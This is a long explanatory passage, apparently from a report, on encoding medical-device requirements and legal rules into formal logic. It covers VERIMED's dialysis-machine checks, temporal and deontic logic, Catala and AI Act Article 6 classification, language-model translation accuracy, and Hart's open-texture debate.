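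The pump rewording is harmless if the volume count restarts with each repetition. The connector rewording is harder to defend, because researchers had already tried it by hand. Arcaini, Bonfanti and colleagues wrote the same "if and only if" formula in *How to assure correctness and safety of medical software* and found it false in their model, where the patient is attached on only one side for a time. Hoang, Snook and colleagues also failed to prove the original requirement in *Validating the Requirements and Design of a Hemodialysis Machine*, and weakened it to require that both connectors be attached during therapy. Both teams had modelled the treatment step by step, which made the contradiction easy to see.

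VERIMED shows its rewordings to the user, who could reject them, but only for requirements that raise disagreement. The 22.5 mmHg requirement was not among the 12, so all five translations of it agreed. This agreement shows that one language model reads the sentence consistently, but the check does not catch a misreading that all five translations share.

The published results list 14 different encodings for the anticoagulant requirement, although the experiment took five translations of each requirement, and the paper does not explain the difference. The number of requirements flagged is therefore safer to rely on than the number of readings for each.

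### Planted faults

Hall and Eiers next altered each of the 64 requirements by hand, for example by changing a threshold, weakening a condition or reversing an action, and put one altered requirement at a time into the model. All 64 faulty models remained consistent. One alteration reversed the machine's required response to fluid colder than 33°C, which had been to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm. The solver could still satisfy every formula by choosing a warmer fluid.

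VERIMED nevertheless detected 63 of the 64 faults, because it also compared each altered formula with the original. In the remaining case, the two formulas were indistinguishable using the 85 available variables. In a separate test, VERIMED detected 249 of 256 alterations (97.3%) in four categories taken from incident reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

These are good results for a tool that compares two versions of a document. A manufacturer revising its requirements could learn which changes affect the machine's behaviour, and in which states. The results are weaker evidence that VERIMED can find a mistake in a first version, because the engineer would have no correct original to compare it with, and the consistency check detected none of the 64.

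### Order in time

Every formula in VERIMED describes a single state of the machine. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that this only approximates requirements about sequence, such as a pump that stops and remains stopped. One of Mashkoor's requirements is that nobody can start the blood pump again after confirming that the dialyzer, the machine's filter, is empty. As a condition on states, it becomes:

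empty confirmed ⇒ pump stopped

Suppose that the machine clears the confirmation when the operator moves to the next screen.

| Moment | Empty confirmed | Pump | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Stopped | Satisfied |
| 2 | No | Stopped | Satisfied |
| 3 | No | Running | Satisfied |

The pump has restarted, yet no single state breaks the formula. Linear temporal logic avoids this by evaluating whole sequences of states. Its operator G means "now and at every later moment", and X means "at the next moment". Arcaini and colleagues encode the requirement as:

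G(empty confirmed ⇒ G(pump stopped))

The outer G applies the requirement at every moment. The inner G requires the condition to hold from the moment of confirmation onward, so the formula is false for the sequence in the table.

Temporal logic can also separate an act from a condition. Mashkoor's requirements do not allow the patient to "be connected" outside the initiation phase. This could mean being attached to the machine, or it could mean the moment at which someone attaches the patient. For either connector, the second reading is:

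G((¬connected ∧ X connected) ⇒ initiation)

Arcaini and colleagues found that their model satisfied the second reading but violated the first, because the patient is still attached when the ending phase begins. They suspected that the second was the intended one but wanted the people responsible for the machine to confirm it.

Linear temporal logic puts events in order but does not measure the time between them, so rules about duration need something more. For example, Mashkoor's machine must stop the pump and sound an alarm if no blood flows for more than 120 seconds during initiation. An engineer can add a variable that counts the seconds without flow and write an ordinary threshold for it, but the formula does not check that the count is correct.

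Another approach is to build clocks into the model. Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, did this for a pump that gives pain relief on request. Their requirement for an alert after a long pause, with x for the time on the clock, is roughly:

(paused ∧ x > maximum pause) leads to alert

"Leads to" means that whenever the left side becomes true, the right side eventually follows. The formula sets no deadline for the alert, so any deadline has to come from the model of the pump.

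Language models can write temporal formulas too, though the results need checking. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models on 15 requirements and still call the task a challenge. According to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), most such methods do not check the structure of a formula, and the resulting errors are hard to notice.

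### An overdose that no requirement prevented

Hall and Eiers also tried VERIMED on 144 requirements for a pain-relief pump. To check for lost meaning, they used a general method: they translated the formulas back into English and then into formulas again. At first 135 matched the originals, and the other nine matched after one round of repair. But this method cannot detect a requirement that is missing from the original document.

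Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements*, had already found such a gap in the same document. They modelled the pump by hand in continuous time. The pump delivers a small background flow, and patients can press a button for an extra dose. Before giving an extra dose, the pump checks that the dose will not take the patient over the maximum for a set period. No requirement makes the pump check the background flow.

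Suppose, using invented figures, that the maximum is 5 mL in any hour, the background flow is 3 mL an hour and each extra dose is 1 mL. The patient presses the button 10, 20 and 30 minutes after the pump starts. By the third request, the pump has delivered 1.5 mL of background flow and 2 mL in extra doses. A third dose would bring the total to 4.5 mL, so the pump allows it. The background flow continues, and the total reaches 5 mL after 40 minutes and 6 mL by the end of the hour.

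The pump document's developers confirmed that they had left out the protection by accident. A model made only of states could include a variable for the dose in the past hour, but the solver could not distinguish the flawed pump from a repaired one unless something connected that variable to the flow rate over time.

The same study found that one part of the document calls for an alarm after 10 seconds of excessive flow and another part calls for one after a minute. A consistency check would not flag this discrepancy, because an alarm after 10 seconds satisfies both requirements. Vašíček and colleagues noticed it by simulating the document's examples. Their method is also limited, because it examines only chosen sequences of events. After they added the missing protection, the search found no overdose, but they do not claim this proves that none is possible.

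### Requirements that stayed outside the formulas

Kim and colleagues, including FDA researchers, sorted the 97 safety requirements for their pump by what they could do with each.

| Result | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized and verified | 20 | No extra dose during the pump's self-test |
| Could be formalized, but the model lacked detail | 23 | Recalculate the remaining drug before each extra dose |
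| Not formalized, but could be checked on the finished pump | 31 | Put a date and time on each log entry |
| Vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Keep interruptions at low flow "minimal" |

The last two rows contain 54 requirements, more than half the total. This count probably overstates the limits of formal language, since another logic could easily express that every log entry has a date and time. But someone has to choose a number before the word "minimal" can be formalized.

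VERIMED, by contrast, produced a formula for every requirement, but a formula can leave the difficult part of a requirement undefined. For example, one requirement is that the dialysis machine bypass the filter if the fluid's concentration is "incorrect". An encoding can represent "concentration incorrect" as a single true-or-false variable without specifying which concentrations are incorrect.

Hoang and colleagues faced a similar problem with a requirement for "optimal" blood flow. They took it to mean a flow as close as possible to the user's setting, and had to invent the physical relationship between flow and pressure because Mashkoor's document does not give one. They concluded that few of the machine's safety properties can be written as constraints on its state, but VERIMED derived 64 such constraints from the same document.

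Writing these models by hand was slow, but it made people read the requirements closely. *Towards the Trustworthy Development of Active Medical Devices* (2017) reports that the developers of another dialysis model corrected more errors while writing and reviewing it than during proof and simulation. Someone still has to read the requirements closely when a language model writes all the formulas in one attempt.

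## Legal rules with exceptions, conflicts and duties after a breach

Hall and Eiers could join the dialysis requirements with "and" because the machine has to satisfy all of them at once. But drafters of statutes usually state a general rule first and then, sometimes many pages later, cancel or change it for particular cases. If the rule and its exception are joined with "and", they contradict each other in those cases. An encoding therefore also has to record which rule takes precedence.

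### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, spent two months translating about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. It has about 500 rules in an extended form of Prolog, a programming language built from statements of the form "A if B and C". Simplified, the Act's opening rule becomes:

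x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK after the Act took effect and a parent of x was then a British citizen or settled in the UK

The program handles exceptions with negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to prove Q fails. The general rule therefore applies unless the program can prove that a person falls under an exception. This is reasonable if the program contains every relevant rule and fact, but Sergot and colleagues warn that it is notoriously hard to find every legal provision that might matter.

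The rule for abandoned babies was harder to encode. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The program should therefore grant citizenship if it cannot prove that the baby was not born to such a parent. But if the program treats failure to prove that a parent qualifies as proof that no parent does, it withholds citizenship from babies whose parents are unknown, which is the opposite of the Act's purpose. The fix was to require positive evidence, so that the contrary is shown only when both parents are known and neither was a citizen or settled.

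If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the program must withdraw its earlier conclusion. This requires a nonmonotonic logic, in which, unlike in ordinary logic, adding a fact can remove a conclusion. The Act has no provision for a child who loses citizenship in this way, and the drafters do not seem to have anticipated the case.

Some decisions stay outside the program. The Act lets the Secretary of State extend one time limit from twelve months to six years, so the program has a rule for each limit, and the six-year rule applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend it. When a term is vague, the program gives a conditional answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character".

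### Default expressions in Catala

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, present a programming language for statutes. Lawyers helped to choose its keywords, and each paragraph of law sits directly above the code that encodes it. The central device is the default expression:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the justification (the condition under which the general rule applies) and c is the consequence. Catala evaluates the exceptions first.

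| Exceptions that apply | Justification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | True or false | Conflict |
| One | True or false | The value of that exception |
| None | True | The consequence, c |
| None | False | Empty |

In US federal tax law, for example, people who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, or $500,000 for certain married couples:

⟨ ⟨ | qualifying couple :- $500,000⟩ | true :- $250,000⟩

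The inner expression has no exceptions of its own. For a qualifying couple, it yields $500,000, which becomes the result of the whole expression. For everyone else, it yields no value, so the general limit applies.

A value means that the rules settle the case. A conflict means that two rules apply and neither has priority. Merigoux and colleagues attribute this to a programmer's error or a fatal flaw in the law. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) interpret a conflict as an ambiguity that someone must resolve by legal argument, and an empty result as a gap in the statute. Neither a conflict nor an empty result is conclusive. Catala reports a conflict even when two exceptions give the same answer, and an expression may be empty because a different article covers the case.

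### Classifying systems under Article 6

Article 6 of the AI Act determines which systems are high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III, it has three layers:

- A system with a listed use is high-risk.
- It is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. The exemption applies to a system meant to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a human assessment.
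- A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work.

A flat list of constraints would be:

listed ⇒ high-risk

(listed ∧ exempt) ⇒ ¬high-risk

(listed ∧ profiling) ⇒ high-risk

An exempt system would then have to be both high-risk and not high-risk, and a solver would find no solution. The default expression avoids this by nesting each exception inside the rule it overrides:

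⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | listed ∧ profiling :- high-risk⟩ | listed ∧ exempt :- not high-risk⟩ | listed :- high-risk⟩

Here are the results for three invented systems.

| System | Listed | Exempt | Profiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts valves to stop a water main from bursting | Yes | No | No | High-risk |
| Copies details from job applications into a table | Yes | Yes | No | Not high-risk |
| Flags finished ratings that depart from a recruiter's usual pattern, using predictions of how each applicant would perform | Yes | Yes | Yes | High-risk |

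The ratings checker's classification changes twice as more facts are considered. Its use in recruitment makes it high-risk, its limited task would exempt it, and its predictions about applicants make it high-risk again. The program that copies details is not high-risk, but that finding still requires its provider to document the assessment and register the system.

The expression has no variable for whether a recruiter makes the final decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect the classification, although it can help show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a system producing a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory.

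Even this short expression is easy to get wrong. The word "listed" has to appear in every layer because Catala evaluates exceptions before the justification. Without it, a music service that profiles its listeners would be classified as high-risk. The four grounds for exemption also have to form a single condition joined by "or". If each were a separate exception, a program that met two of them would cause a conflict, even though both lead to the same answer.

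The exemption can also be read in two ways. Freshfields, another law firm, says a system qualifies if it meets at least one of the four conditions. A stricter reading could also require the system to pose a low risk. Both readings give the same result for a program that copies applications accurately, but they may give different results for one that often garbles people's qualifications. Catala can encode either reading but cannot determine which one is correct.

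Once someone has settled these points, the whole rule fits in an ordinary formula, with ⇔ for "exactly when":

high-risk under Annex III ⇔ listed ∧ (profiling ∨ ¬exempt)

This gives the same answers as the default expression for every listed system. An engineer can therefore give Article 6 to an SMT solver if someone first works out the order of the exceptions. The default expression is easier to check against the text because each layer corresponds to a passage of the Act.

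The July amendment illustrates such a conflict. Under the new definition in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for convenience and similar purposes. Article 6(1b) brings back those whose failure would endanger health and safety, but does not mention property. Suppose a convenience feature in an appliance could flood an empty cellar but could not hurt anyone. The definition includes it, Article 6(1a) excludes it, and Article 6(1b) may not apply. If the programmer has not ranked Article 6(1a) above the definition, Catala stops with a conflict. Most lawyers would presumably rank Article 6(1a) higher, since the exclusion would otherwise have very little effect, but somebody has to make that decision.

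Annex III does not list AI components of dialysis machines, so none of the three layers applies to such a component and the outcome is empty. Article 6(1) separately covers products that need outside assessment, so the Act has no gap here. But Catala treats yes-or-no conditions as false by default, so a program that encoded only the Annex III route would report that the component was not high-risk.

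### Duties that arise after a breach

Most of the AI Act sets out duties rather than classifying systems, and people can breach those duties. Deontic logic, the logic of duties, has an operator O for this, where O(p) means that p is obligatory, whether or not p is true. A prohibition of p is O(¬p), and a permission, in the weakest sense, is the absence of a prohibition, ¬O(¬p). A plain constraint requiring p has no such operator and rules out every state in which p is false.

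The difference matters when a breach creates a new duty. High-risk systems must conform to the Act. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider that a system does not conform must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. With withdrawal standing for all four remedies, the plain constraints are:

conforms

¬conforms ⇒ withdrawn

| Conforms | Withdrawn | Plain constraints | Duties breached |
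|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Permit | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Permit | 0 |
| No | Yes | Forbid | 1 |
| No | No | Forbid | 2 |

Once an inspector finds a nonconforming system, the facts contradict the upper constraint and a solver can find no solution. As with the dialysis alarm that could never sound, a check that searches for counterexamples would then find none and accept any answer, including leaving the system on sale. Deleting the upper constraint removes the contradiction, but the encoding then permits a provider to sell a nonconforming system and withdraw it later.

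The constraints also forbid the behaviours in the bottom two rows equally, although a provider who withdraws a faulty system is in a better legal position than one who keeps selling it. A single set of permitted behaviours cannot express this difference. A faithful encoding of such duties has to separate permitted from forbidden behaviours and also rank the forbidden ones as the law does.

Writing the duties as O(conforms) and ¬conforms ⇒ O(withdrawn) removes the immediate contradiction, because a system that ought to conform may fail to. But the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this form can still lead to a contradiction. Suppose a contract also obliges the provider to keep supplying the system if it conforms, written O(conforms ⇒ ¬withdrawn). Together with the duty to conform, this implies that the provider ought not to withdraw the system. But the provider also ought to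 withdraw it because it does not conform, and standard deontic logic does not allow both obligations.

Later deontic logics avoid the problem by making the duty itself conditional. O(withdrawn | ¬conforms) means that the provider withdraws the system in the best situations where the system does not conform. The contractual duty concerns the best situations where the system does conform, so the two duties no longer conflict.

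In defeasible logics, much as in Catala, a rule holds unless a higher-priority rule overrides it, but the priorities are usually listed separately. When two rules conflict and neither has priority, a typical defeasible logic draws neither conclusion, whereas Catala reports an error. Some versions also arrange duties in a chain. For example, a system must conform, and if it does not, the provider must withdraw it. Whoever writes the chain has to decide whether the later duty compensates for the breach or only limits the damage. For the AI Act, withdrawal should probably be treated as limiting the damage, since it does not undo the original breach.

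An engineer who wants to keep an ordinary solver can give each breach its own variable:

breach 1 ⇔ ¬conforms

breach 2 ⇔ ¬conforms ∧ ¬withdrawn

The solver can now represent all four situations and list the breaches in each. The encoding no longer gives a single result of satisfied or violated, and an authority still has to decide how serious each breach is. Any time limit for the withdrawal would also need temporal logic or a clock, as the rules for the blood pump do.

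Heydari and Leowald propose adding obligation, permission and prohibition to Catala, and letting one duty serve as a condition for another. Their article describes a design and works through legal examples, but does not test how well such a language handles real breaches.

### Errors found and accuracy measured

While encoding French family benefits in Catala, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation. According to Heydari and Leowald, the implementation diverged from what the legislature intended on fine distinctions that became visible only through formalization. The case shows that encoding a statute can reveal mistakes in software already in use, though one bug is not enough to estimate how common such mistakes are.

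Reviewers can miss errors even in readable code. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students without programming experience a short Catala program with a deliberate error, a "≤" changed to "≥". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had spotted the error. The students were French and the law was American, so specialists might do better.

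Automatic translation has worked best on tax forms. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had AI models turn 26 forms and their instructions into programs with one function for each cell. The system checked each cell against sample returns written by people and rewrote the functions whose results differed. For 2025, OpenAI's GPT-6 got 66% of returns completely right when it worked them out directly with web search, and 100% of unseen returns right when it used the repaired programs. These percentages seem to come from about 50 and 40 returns respectively, so the size of the gap is approximate. For 2024, the programs got all 51 returns right.

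A program that scores perfectly on these returns can still contain errors in exceptions, because the 51 returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the programs, and an exception is typically a branch. Han and colleagues also checked whether 50 random cells written by another model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched a reference program for all inputs, and proved that 43 did. Of the other seven, six contained errors by the model and one revealed an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

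Forms are also easier than statutes, because officials have already worked out the exceptions and put them in order. For French tax law itself, Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 produced was syntactically valid, though syntactically valid code can still encode the wrong rule.

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports many such programs for the EU's data protection law. Some AI agents wrote invented cases, facts and rules with exceptions, and others scored them. From the 400 samples that passed, human reviewers chose 120 of the clearest and sorted them into good and bad. The study gives no overall accuracy rate, but the bad samples are informative because most of their rules were logically valid.

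In one case, an occupational health provider could lawfully process workers' medical data under an exception for health professionals. The encoding had no separate variable for each organization, so the exception also covered the employer's personnel department, which was not entitled to it. In another, the encoding made a person's right to a copy of their data depend on an identity check, so the right did not exist while the check was in progress. The check should only have delayed the release of the data. Catala's nesting would not have prevented either error, because in both cases the exception or condition was attached to the wrong thing.

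In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate twenty traffic rules into Prolog, one sentence at a time. The rules concerned solid white lines and came from German court decisions. The model translated 15 correctly (75%) when the prompt made it describe the driving scene first, compared with 12 (60%) and 11 (55%) with two simpler methods. The test used only twenty rules and an old model, so it is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

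The missing priorities are a more lasting concern. One rule forbids cargo to project over the centre line, while another permits properly stored cargo to do so if the traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and oncoming traffic would not. The best method translated both correctly, but a program containing both could still classify the same load as prohibited and permitted, a conflict that scoring each rule separately cannot detect. Zin and colleagues report that the model captured many exceptions marked with "unless" in the text but did not consistently set an order between conflicting rules.

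### The cost of keeping the structure

Exceptions, exceptions to exceptions, legal presumptions and duties after a breach can all be encoded faithfully once their order of priority is settled. The text sometimes sets this order with a word such as "notwithstanding". Where it does not, a lawyer has to supply the order, and the encoding should record that choice as an interpretation.

The encoding is usually longer and more explicit than the statute. For the US tax rule on home sales, the programmer had to specify that two years means 730 days, and that the periods of owning and living in the home need not overlap. The British Nationality Act contains phrases such as "would have done so but for his having died". Each such phrase needed a separate set of rules for people who had died, which Sergot and colleagues found extremely tedious. They also had to rewrite earlier rules when they encoded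 later sections, and once there were hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether a small change was easy.

AI models may take over much of this work, as they have with tax forms. By comparison, Han and colleagues estimate that Direct File, the US government's filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to develop. AI will save less where lawyers have to decide which rules take priority or which organization an exception covers.

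Even a perfect formal structure can only derive a result from the inputs it is given. The formula for Article 6 specifies exactly how "listed", "exempt" and "profiling" combine, but someone must still judge whether a task is "narrow" or a risk "significant".

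## Terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonable"

People who doubt that law can become code usually point first to words such as "narrow", "significant" and "appropriate", which appear throughout the AI Act. The philosophical idea behind this doubt was originally about words that seem much more precise.

### Waismann's gold and Hart's park

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts determine whether the word applies. One of Waismann's examples was a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but gave off a new kind of radiation. Nobody has decided whether to call such a substance gold, because nobody has needed to. Waismann thought most words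 for things in the world were like this, since a definition limits a word's use only in the respects that have mattered so far.

Ambiguity and vagueness are different problems. "Sanction" is ambiguous because it can mean either to approve or to penalise, and a drafter can fix this by choosing another word. "Tall" is vague because it has no sharp boundary, but people can agree on one, such as the 1.835 metres that Shapiro and Roberts suggest. "Mother" was neither ambiguous nor vague until technology made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and another to raise it. A drafter could have resolved this in advance only by foreseeing the technology.

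*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Gold may have a fixed nature, in which case the strange substance either is gold or isn't, whatever anyone currently believes. This is harder to say of "vehicle" or "appropriate", since no science will discover their true boundaries.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart applied the idea to law in 1961. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he discusses a rule that bars vehicles from a park. Hart says the rule has a core of settled meaning, which includes motor cars, and a "penumbra of doubt" around that core. Bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some features with motor cars, so the wording does not settle whether they are allowed.

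Hart argues that better drafting cannot remove the doubt entirely. Legislators do not know every combination of facts that will arise, and they have not decided what they want in situations they never imagined. When they banned cars from the park, they chose quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they have not yet decided whether quiet also matters more than the pleasure of children playing with electric toy cars.

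Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, disputed that the core is settled. He imagined that some residents wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that for Fuller, nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without considering the rule's purpose. If Fuller is right, an encoding can be wrong even where the word seems clear.

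"Reasonable" is more open than "vehicle". Most objects clearly are or are not vehicles, but in many ordinary situations it is unclear what reasonable care requires. Hart treats this openness as a deliberate technique for regulating activities too varied for a list of required actions. Applying the duty means weighing the harm a precaution prevents against the burden it imposes. Stopping to look and listen for traffic is almost no burden, unless the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital.

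### Fixing the content before or after the act

Economists describe the same choice in terms of timing. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, typically from a court. The distinction doesn't depend on how detailed the law is. A very long table of speed limits for every road, vehicle and type of weather would still be a rule.

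By this definition, an engineer who encodes a standard as a threshold has turned it into a rule, however many conditions the formula contains. The engineer has also made a decision that a court would otherwise have made later, once it knew the facts of the case.

Replacing such a term with a fixed limit is sometimes an improvement. Working out the limit in advance takes effort, but this is worthwhile if the same situation comes up thousands of times. People can also plan around a known limit, whereas someone under a duty of reasonable care may find out what the duty required only when a court rules that they have breached it.

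### The argument against a complete encoding

The argument from open texture has five steps:

1. In some cases, nothing settles whether a term in the requirement applies.
2. A constraint gives an answer, satisfied or violated, in every case.
3. The encoding therefore decides cases that the requirement left open.
4. A faithful encoding permits exactly what the requirement permits, so it cannot decide those cases.
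5. No encoding of a requirement that depends on such a term is faithful.

If the park rule is settled for motor cars but open for bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates, a programmer has to decide whether it applies to each of those three. There are therefore 2³ = 8 possible encodings that treat motor cars correctly. All eight are consistent with the rule, but none follows from it.

The encoding keeps everything the rule settled about motor cars and adds three decisions by the programmer. The argument therefore shows added content at least as much as lost content. A court loses the ability to decide about roller skates after seeing how people use them. Hart describes fixing such answers beforehand as settling issues "in advance, but also in the dark". He was criticising lawyers who freeze the meaning of a word, so people can make this mistake without a computer.

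Added content does little harm when doubtful cases are rare or when someone can easily reverse a wrong answer. A hospital that sets a stricter limit on its pumps than the law requires also adds content, but this gives patients no reason to complain. The harm is greater when a term such as "reasonable" leaves many cases in doubt and the people affected have no practical way to challenge the result. Fuller's truck memorial is a more serious problem because an encoding that bans it may contradict the requirement.

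### How much of a law uses such words

An experiment published in 2024 tried to measure how common open-textured words are. The researchers used "open texture" broadly, to include ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts such as justice. Of the 26 participants, 20 law students from Maastricht University did the main task in pairs. They read parts of four European texts: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on personal data in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Each student read about 5,000 words.

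The students first marked words alone, then reviewed their partner's list and said which entries they accepted. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.24 when the students worked alone and 0.70 after they saw each other's lists. In the first round, the students marked 761 different words, but partners agreed on only 106. The second-round figure probably measures people's willingness to accept a reasonable suggestion more than what they notice unprompted.

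Students also rated how open-textured each word was, from 1 to 5. In the second round, partners who agreed that a word was open-textured still differed by an average of 1.26 points, compared with the 1.6 expected from two people picking ratings at random. The researchers nevertheless considered the difference small.

In the four texts, 65.9% of clauses contained at least one open-textured word from the students' final list, compared with 59.9% for an earlier list that four people drew up. In the first round, 48% of GDPR clauses contained a word that partners agreed was open-textured, while 74.8% contained a word that anyone had marked, so the result depends heavily on how much agreement is required to count a word.

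These percentages do not apply to law in general. The researchers chose texts they expected to contain many such words, and the students ignored court decisions and other laws that might have settled some of the meanings. The percentages for a tax code would presumably be much lower. Even in these texts, over a third of the clauses contained no word from the students' list.

### Leaving the word to a person

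The argument's second step is its weakest. A set of constraints does not have to settle every case, because an engineer can leave the difficult word as a predicate and have a person supply its value. The British Nationality Act program did this with "good character". The clear cases can still go into the formulas:

violation ⇔ (vehicle ∧ in the park)

motor car ⇒ vehicle

For any object in the park, the engineer can use an SMT solver to check whether "violation" could be true, and then whether it could be false. For a motor car, it can only be true. For roller skates, it can be either, because no formula fixes the value of "vehicle". The software can then refer the case to a person instead of settling a question that the rule left open.

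The drawback is that the formulas may contain very little. For Article 15's accuracy duty, the same approach gives something like "level appropriate ⇒ duty met". This is faithful, but nearly all of the duty is inside the predicate, so a proof of compliance would have to assume that the level is appropriate, which is what a regulator wants to know. Two officials could reach different answers on that question for identical systems. The list of clear cases also needs care, because adding "truck ⇒ vehicle" would prohibit Fuller's memorial.

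### Checking the structure of an argument

Heydari and Leowald propose a system in which an AI model writes legal analyses and a separate program checks them, with two tiers of guarantee. For questions that the rules fully determine, the program would prove that the result follows from the encoded rules. One of their examples is a filing deadline in German law, where a period of one month from January 31 ends on the last day of February. For open-textured questions, the program would certify only that the argument includes every required step and that the steps follow from one another.

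Heydari and Leowald illustrate the second tier with the US Congress's power to regulate commerce between states. One way to justify a federal law is to show that the activity it regulates substantially affects that commerce. They list five factors for this test, including whether the activity is economic and whether its connection to interstate commerce is too remote. For each factor, the AI model must enter "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The program rejects an analysis that omits a factor, takes the factors in the wrong order or treats them inconsistently.

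A program that reliably catches a missing factor would be useful to lawyers. But it would also accept five badly reasoned justifications if they were complete and in order. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that no formal system can judge whether an activity is "economic in nature".

The structure itself can also contain a mistake. One of the five factors is whether the law ties the regulated conduct to movement between states. Under the consistency check, an analysis that records "supports" for this factor should have ended earlier, in a different category. No valid five-factor analysis can therefore record "supports" for it, just as the dialysis alarm could never sound. Heydari and Leowald may intend this, but it means even the order of the questions is a legal interpretation that somebody could dispute.

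### Letting precedents rank the reasons

As Heydari and Leowald explain the philosopher John Horty's account, courts are bound by how earlier decisions ranked the reasons for and against applying a word. Horty's account, set out in work from 2011 and 2025, develops a proposal by Grant Lamond and does not rely on Hart's settled core of meaning.

Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle. The reason in favour, D, was that it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians. The reason against, R, was that people ride it for recreation. By deciding as it did, the court ranked D above R:

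R < D

Later courts have to respect this ranking. In the table, E stands for emergency use, which no court has yet weighed.

| Object | Reason to call it a vehicle | Reason not to | What the court may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised scooter | D | R | Must call it a vehicle |
| Child's tricycle | None | R | Must not call it a vehicle |
| Ambulance | D | E | May decide either way |

If the court lets the ambulance in because of E, it adds D < E to the ranking, and a later court must also let in a fire engine on an emergency call. As courts add to the ranking, a solver can check that no two reasons each outrank the other.

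This method has an advantage over a programmer's threshold because the added content comes from courts, which have the authority to add it. Heydari and Leowald expect fewer open cases as decisions accumulate. That seems likely for recurring disputes, but one new feature can reopen a question. If the scooter's rider is unable to walk, the court has a reason that did not arise in the moped case. Someone must also judge whether D is present. "Speeds dangerous to pedestrians", for example, is a doubtful description of a scooter that cannot exceed 10 km/h.

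Higher courts can also undo a ranking. Heydari and Leowald mention a US case about whether a dredge was a "vessel". The court of appeals treated the matter as settled by an earlier decision that a comparable construction platform was not a vessel. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that the dredge was one.

The method has almost no case law to draw on for the AI Act, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply and no court has had to rank reasons under them.

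### Keeping several readings

An engineer can also encode more than one interpretation. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, uses the example of a scooter in the park to show how two courts could reason in the same way and reach opposite results. A court fines the driver if it reads "vehicle" to include scooters, and otherwise does not. Software could run each case under both readings and report a definite answer only where they agree. Hall and Eiers already use a solver to find the states on which two translations of a dialysis requirement differ, and the same queries would find the cases on which two legal readings differ.

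The result shows users whether a legal dispute affects them. A business whose product complies under every listed reading can ignore the dispute, while one whose product complies under only one reading knows to ask a lawyer. The number of combinations grows quickly (ten disputed words with two readings each give 1,024), but a solver can search them without a person writing each one out.

The method cannot include a reading that nobody has thought of. A list of readings of "vehicle" written before anyone proposed the memorial would probably not have included one that exempted trucks on pedestals. When the listed readings disagree, someone still has to choose between them.

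### Who may fix the meaning

Some lawyers would object to fixing the meaning of a legal term in code, even if the code were technically excellent. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver argues that law protects people partly because they can dispute what its words ought to mean in their own situation. When officials write code that applies a rule automatically, they make the rule, interpret it and decide what exceptions are possible, although the courts are supposed to have final authority over interpretation. People who can read only the published text may also understand the law differently from those with access to the code.

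Diver accepts that any rule can be formalised, but objects to who does it and what effect the result has. Diver is much less worried about software that labels the sections of a statute or finds logical errors in a draft, because the enacted text stays open to argument.

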